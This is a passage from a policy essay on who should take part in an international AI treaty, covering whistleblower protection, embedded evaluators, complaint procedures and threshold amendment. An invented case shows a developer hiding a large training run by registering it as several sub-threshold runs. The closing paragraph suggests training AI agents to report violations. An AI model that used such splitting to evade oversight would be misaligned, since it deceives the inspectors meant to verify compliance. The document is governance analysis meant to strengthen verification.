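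Scher and colleagues, who work at a research institute that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, drafted a full treaty. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern a coalition open to all states. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need advance registration and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The Council could invite other states to its debates, but only its members would make decisions, by consensus.

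Nobody outside government has a place on this council, but the draft depends on outsiders for information. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who report a breach in good faith, along with their families. States must offer them asylum, and contracts that forbid such reports have no force. Punishing a whistleblower would breach the treaty.

Another requirement weakens this protection. The treaty's technical body must give the United States and China all its information about compliance, unfiltered. An engineer in California who reported a secret American run would therefore be reporting to a body that must share the report's contents with Washington. The draft tells the body to protect identities, but when few people know about a run, the details of a report may be enough to identify its source.

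The other weakness is that inspecting a suspicious site needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues also expect the two countries to check on each other through their intelligence services, which may be realistic but leaves everyone else dependent on what those services choose to share.

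### AI companies

AI companies know how to split a training run between buildings, which records show what a chip has been doing, and how a developer might disguise one kind of work as another. Inspectors would need all of this knowledge, but the companies would also be the main subjects of the inspections.

The test suggested by the chemical and tobacco treaties is whether an industry could prosper if every state complied. For an AI agreement, the answer depends on the clause. Registering training runs would cost a large developer little, so the chemical industry's help with inspection rules is a reasonable precedent. A cap on what models may do could rule out the product that investors are paying for, so the tobacco treaty's safeguards against industry influence are more relevant there. Leading developers might also welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

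Some companies may want to be held to account. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) draws on a survey of 32 private-sector actors. The most common view among them was that stronger mandatory accountability would improve results for their own organizations and the public. The sample is small, and firms that answer such surveys may be unusually cooperative. The paper recommends defining each participant's role in advance and requiring reports that independent reviewers can assess.

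Companies should advise on the technical annexes by giving written answers to questions from governments. They should not sit in the sessions that set the limits or on the committee that judges breaches. Governments should publish the advice with trade secrets removed.

Capture remains a danger because officials may be unable to tell whether a company is right that a check is impossible. They would need technical experts who do not work for a developer, and trial inspections at real data centres. Inspectors who had never learned how a training run works would be easy to fool, so excluding the industry altogether, as its critics may prefer, could also weaken inspections.

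### Workers

Laboratory staff have a claim to a seat because they can see how AI models are built. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the people whom developers credited with building their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice something wrong, such as data-centre technicians, suppliers and finance staff.

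People whose jobs AI affects have a different claim to a seat. They are far more numerous, and their unions can show whom they represent better than most campaign groups can. But a federation of office workers has no special knowledge of whether a developer has hidden a training run. Pay, dismissal and automated management belong at the International Labour Organization (ILO), where unions already vote, and adding them to a security agreement could make it harder to conclude. However, an agreement that leaves out jobs may win less public support.

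The agreement could also harm some workers directly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban some research, let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and set up monitoring of where former specialists work. Governments could abuse these powers to harass people. Researchers should therefore be able to report mistreatment by inspectors or governments, as well as hidden training runs. Unions could file either kind of complaint for them, so that an engineer does not have to face a government and an employer alone.

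### Civil society and independent researchers

Campaign groups are unelected, and they disagree too much for a single delegate to represent them all. Some want to halt the development of systems more capable than people, while the unions and campaigners who wrote to Rishi Sunak in 2023 thought governments were already paying too much attention to speculative dangers.

Democratic governments can fairly say that they already represent the public, but not every party to an AI agreement would be a democracy, and people in countries outside the talks would also bear the risk. A better reason than representation to admit civil society groups is that they can test a government's public claims, help frightened witnesses, and tell parliaments and newspapers when nobody has acted on a complaint.

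Groups with observer seats should choose their own delegates for fixed terms and publish their funding. Rivals could then challenge a group they suspected a government or company controlled, though some controlled groups would still get in, as the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative found with its national groups. Independent researchers should have separate seats because their claim is based on expertise. A scientist can judge whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous ability without claiming to speak for anyone.

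The three groups would then have different roles at each stage:

| Task | Who decides | AI companies | Workers | Civil society and independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Governments | Advise on technical annexes | Comment on drafts | Comment on drafts; researchers also advise on annexes |
| Adoption | Governments | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Verification | International inspectors | Provide access and records | Report breaches, attend interviews | Researchers work as evaluators inside companies |
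| Complaints | Independent committee, then governments | May report rivals; must answer | May complain, with protection | May complain and nominate committee members |
| Amendment | Governments | Advise | Comment | Researchers publish an opinion before governments loosen a limit |

### Drafting and adoption

Governments could negotiate the main limits in private but publish the draft text at fixed points, without revealing which delegation proposed what. Outsiders might get two weeks to comment. They could also consult their own members about the text, which the Council of Europe's observers could not easily do. Two weeks would add little to talks that last for months, and governments could skip a comment round in an emergency.

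Campaigners would object, often correctly, that governments had settled the central bargain before anyone else saw it. Their best chance to influence it would come earlier, through private talks with individual delegations, as in the Kimberley Process. A right to file complaints would help them more than most changes to the limits, because governments drafting alone have little reason to invite complaints about themselves.

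Only states should vote on adoption. Unions can point to what their votes achieved at the ILO, but governments have shared votes only where a breach does them little harm. If unions or companies insisted on voting on militarily important limits, the United States and China would probably negotiate somewhere else. It would also be hard to give unions a vote and refuse one to AI companies.

The agreement should not require unanimity. It could take effect once the countries with the leading developers had ratified it. In democracies, ratification would also give parliaments, unions and companies a chance to argue about the text in public.

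### Verification by people inside companies

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an AI agreement. Three depend on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The technical methods still need a lot of research, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year.

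A telephone hotline would not be enough, because a government that was hiding a run could watch the staff who knew about it. Baker and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

1. The developer regularly sends its relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control.
2. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower does not stand out.
3. Each employee checks the developer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. The inspectors can't read the declarations, and the developer can't see the employee's screen.
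4. The employee tells the inspectors, within agreed limits, whether the declarations match what they know.

Employees could expose a false declaration without handing over code or knowing that a larger breach existed. Payments might encourage them to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips lead to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. An AI agreement could likewise pay only for reports that inspectors confirm, to discourage invented ones.

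Nobody has tried this against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues consider its effectiveness unclear because a government could use a small, loyal and closely watched team.

Independent evaluators who work inside companies are another source of information, and some developers have begun to admit them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release misses important risks. A company may use the model internally long before then, and the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from such access, but the reasoning is sound, and an agreement that covered only finished models would miss the same risks.

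In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

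The first results show both the value and the weakness of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

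OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. No treaty obliges OpenAI to give evaluators access, so it could presumably narrow that access again.

An international agreement could require companies to give evaluators access. An international body would appoint the evaluators and pay them from a common fund, and companies would have no power to dismiss them. Evaluators would give inspectors their full findings on compliance, and a company could redact only the public version. Evaluators should also move between companies every few years, because they may come to share the outlook of staff they work alongside for a long time.

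Companies and governments would fear that the international body might leak their secrets to a rival state. The risk is real, and Scher and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of their proposal. Evaluators could reduce it by working on site and passing on only what inspectors need, such as the size of a training run, its dates and the chips it used. Inspectors can tell that a developer crossed the threshold without knowing the training method.

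### Complaints

Anyone with relevant information should be able to file a complaint, including staff, contractors, evaluators, unions and rival companies. An independent committee should have to examine every credible complaint. AI researchers, unions and civil society groups could nominate candidates for the committee, as environmental groups can under the Aarhus Convention.

The deadlines would have to be much shorter than those of existing bodies. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, but only another state can start this procedure. The simplest improvement would be to let the committee start it too, in response to a complaint from anyone.

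Such a right would attract false complaints. A company might file one to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory, and an intelligence service might invent one to embarrass another country. The committee should therefore request records first and send inspectors only if the records do not settle the matter. The draft by Scher and colleagues also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. This would prevent harassment, but a large country with many data centres might need a higher limit.

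The accused government must not be able to block an inspection on its own. One option is to let each inspection go ahead unless most of the other states object. A government could still refuse to let inspectors in, and no complaint procedure can prevent that. But the refusal would be a breach visible to every other state, and they could respond without first proving what was inside the building.

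### Amendment

A fixed limit on the computing power used for training becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Suppose that each year they need only a third as many operations to reach a given result. After two years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10^24, so the limit would be nine times looser.

The researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues reviewed suggested revising thresholds at intervals from a couple of months to a year. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it alone.

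An agreement would be safer if its limits were easier to tighten than to loosen. A tighter limit proposed by the technical body could take effect after 30 days unless a majority of states objected. Loosening a limit would require a large majority of governments, and independent researchers would first publish an opinion on the risks. Governments could ignore the opinion, but they would have to explain why.

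Companies would complain that they cannot plan a billion-dollar project if the limit may change next month. Exempting runs that inspectors have already approved, unless a run turns out to be dangerous, would answer much of this complaint. Companies should also be able to show that a proposed limit would restrict harmless work, such as medical research. But they should not have the power that shipowners have under the maritime convention, where each group can block an amendment, because developers could then keep an outdated limit in place for as long as it suited them.

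### An invented case of a hidden training run

Five states, A to E, agree that developers must register every training run above 10^24 operations before it starts. A developer in State D wants to carry out a run of 3 × 10^24 operations in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips complete about 10^22 operations in a week. The developer's 800 chips can therefore do 5 × 10^23 a week, and the run will take six weeks. The developer records it as six one-week runs. Each is half the threshold, so the developer registers none of them.

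At the end of the second week, an engineer who schedules the computing work notices that the second run started from the model the first produced. The third is about to start from the result of the second. The engineer realizes that these are all a single run, with four weeks left.

| Design | If State D's government is honest | If State D's government approved the run |
|---|---|---|
| States only | The national regulator can stop the run within days | The report goes nowhere unless another state learns of it |
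| Observers without a vote | The same, with publicity if the regulator is slow | Publicity, but nobody has to investigate |
| Protected complaint right | The regulator or the inspectors can stop the run | Inspectors arrive in the fourth week, or State D openly refuses them |
| Outsiders with votes | The same as states only | Little change under majority voting; more ways to block an inspection under consensus |

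If only states have seats, the engineer could report the run to State D's regulator. An honest regulator could visit the data centre the next morning, sooner than any international body. But if State D's ministers knew about the run, the regulator might pass the engineer's name to the developer. The engineer could instead go to State A's embassy and risk prosecution for spying. State A could then ask the five-state council for an inspection, but State D could block it if the council decides by consensus.

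**Observers without a vote.** The engineer tells a campaign group that attends the council's meetings. The next meeting may be months away, and the council does not have to act on what the group says there. The group could publish the story immediately, which might frighten the developer into stopping. But publishing would also alert the developer, which could then delete records and probably work out who had talked. The group's best option may be to persuade State A to take up the case.

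**Protected complaint right.** All the developer's technical staff visit the inspectors regularly, and the engineer's turn comes in the third week. The committee asks several developers for their computing records so that the request does not point to one person. State D has five days to hand over its developer's records, which show that each run began from the previous result. The inspectors must then get access within 24 hours unless three of the other four states object. The inspectors arrive in the fourth week, with about two weeks of training left. If State D refuses to let them in, the run may continue, but the other states can respond immediately, for example by stopping chip exports. The engineer may still have to leave the country, so the offer of asylum matters.

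**Outsiders with votes.** If a union federation, a civil society group and an association of AI developers join the five states on the council, it has eight votes, and under majority rule an inspection needs five. If the union and the civil society group vote for an inspection and the developers vote against, it still needs three states, as it did when only the states voted. If the developers also vote for it, two states are enough, but then most states would have opposed an inspection whose findings they would have to enforce. Under a consensus rule, the developers' association could block the inspection alone. Votes would give the engineer allies on the council, as unions have at the ILO, but the accused company's association would also hear about the case before the inspectors arrived.

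All four designs depend on somebody noticing the run. If the developer had used five loyal employees and left the scheduling to AI agents, there might have been no engineer to report it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train their AI agents to report violations and refuse to help with them. A developer could remove that training, but it would need staff to do so, and any of them could report it.
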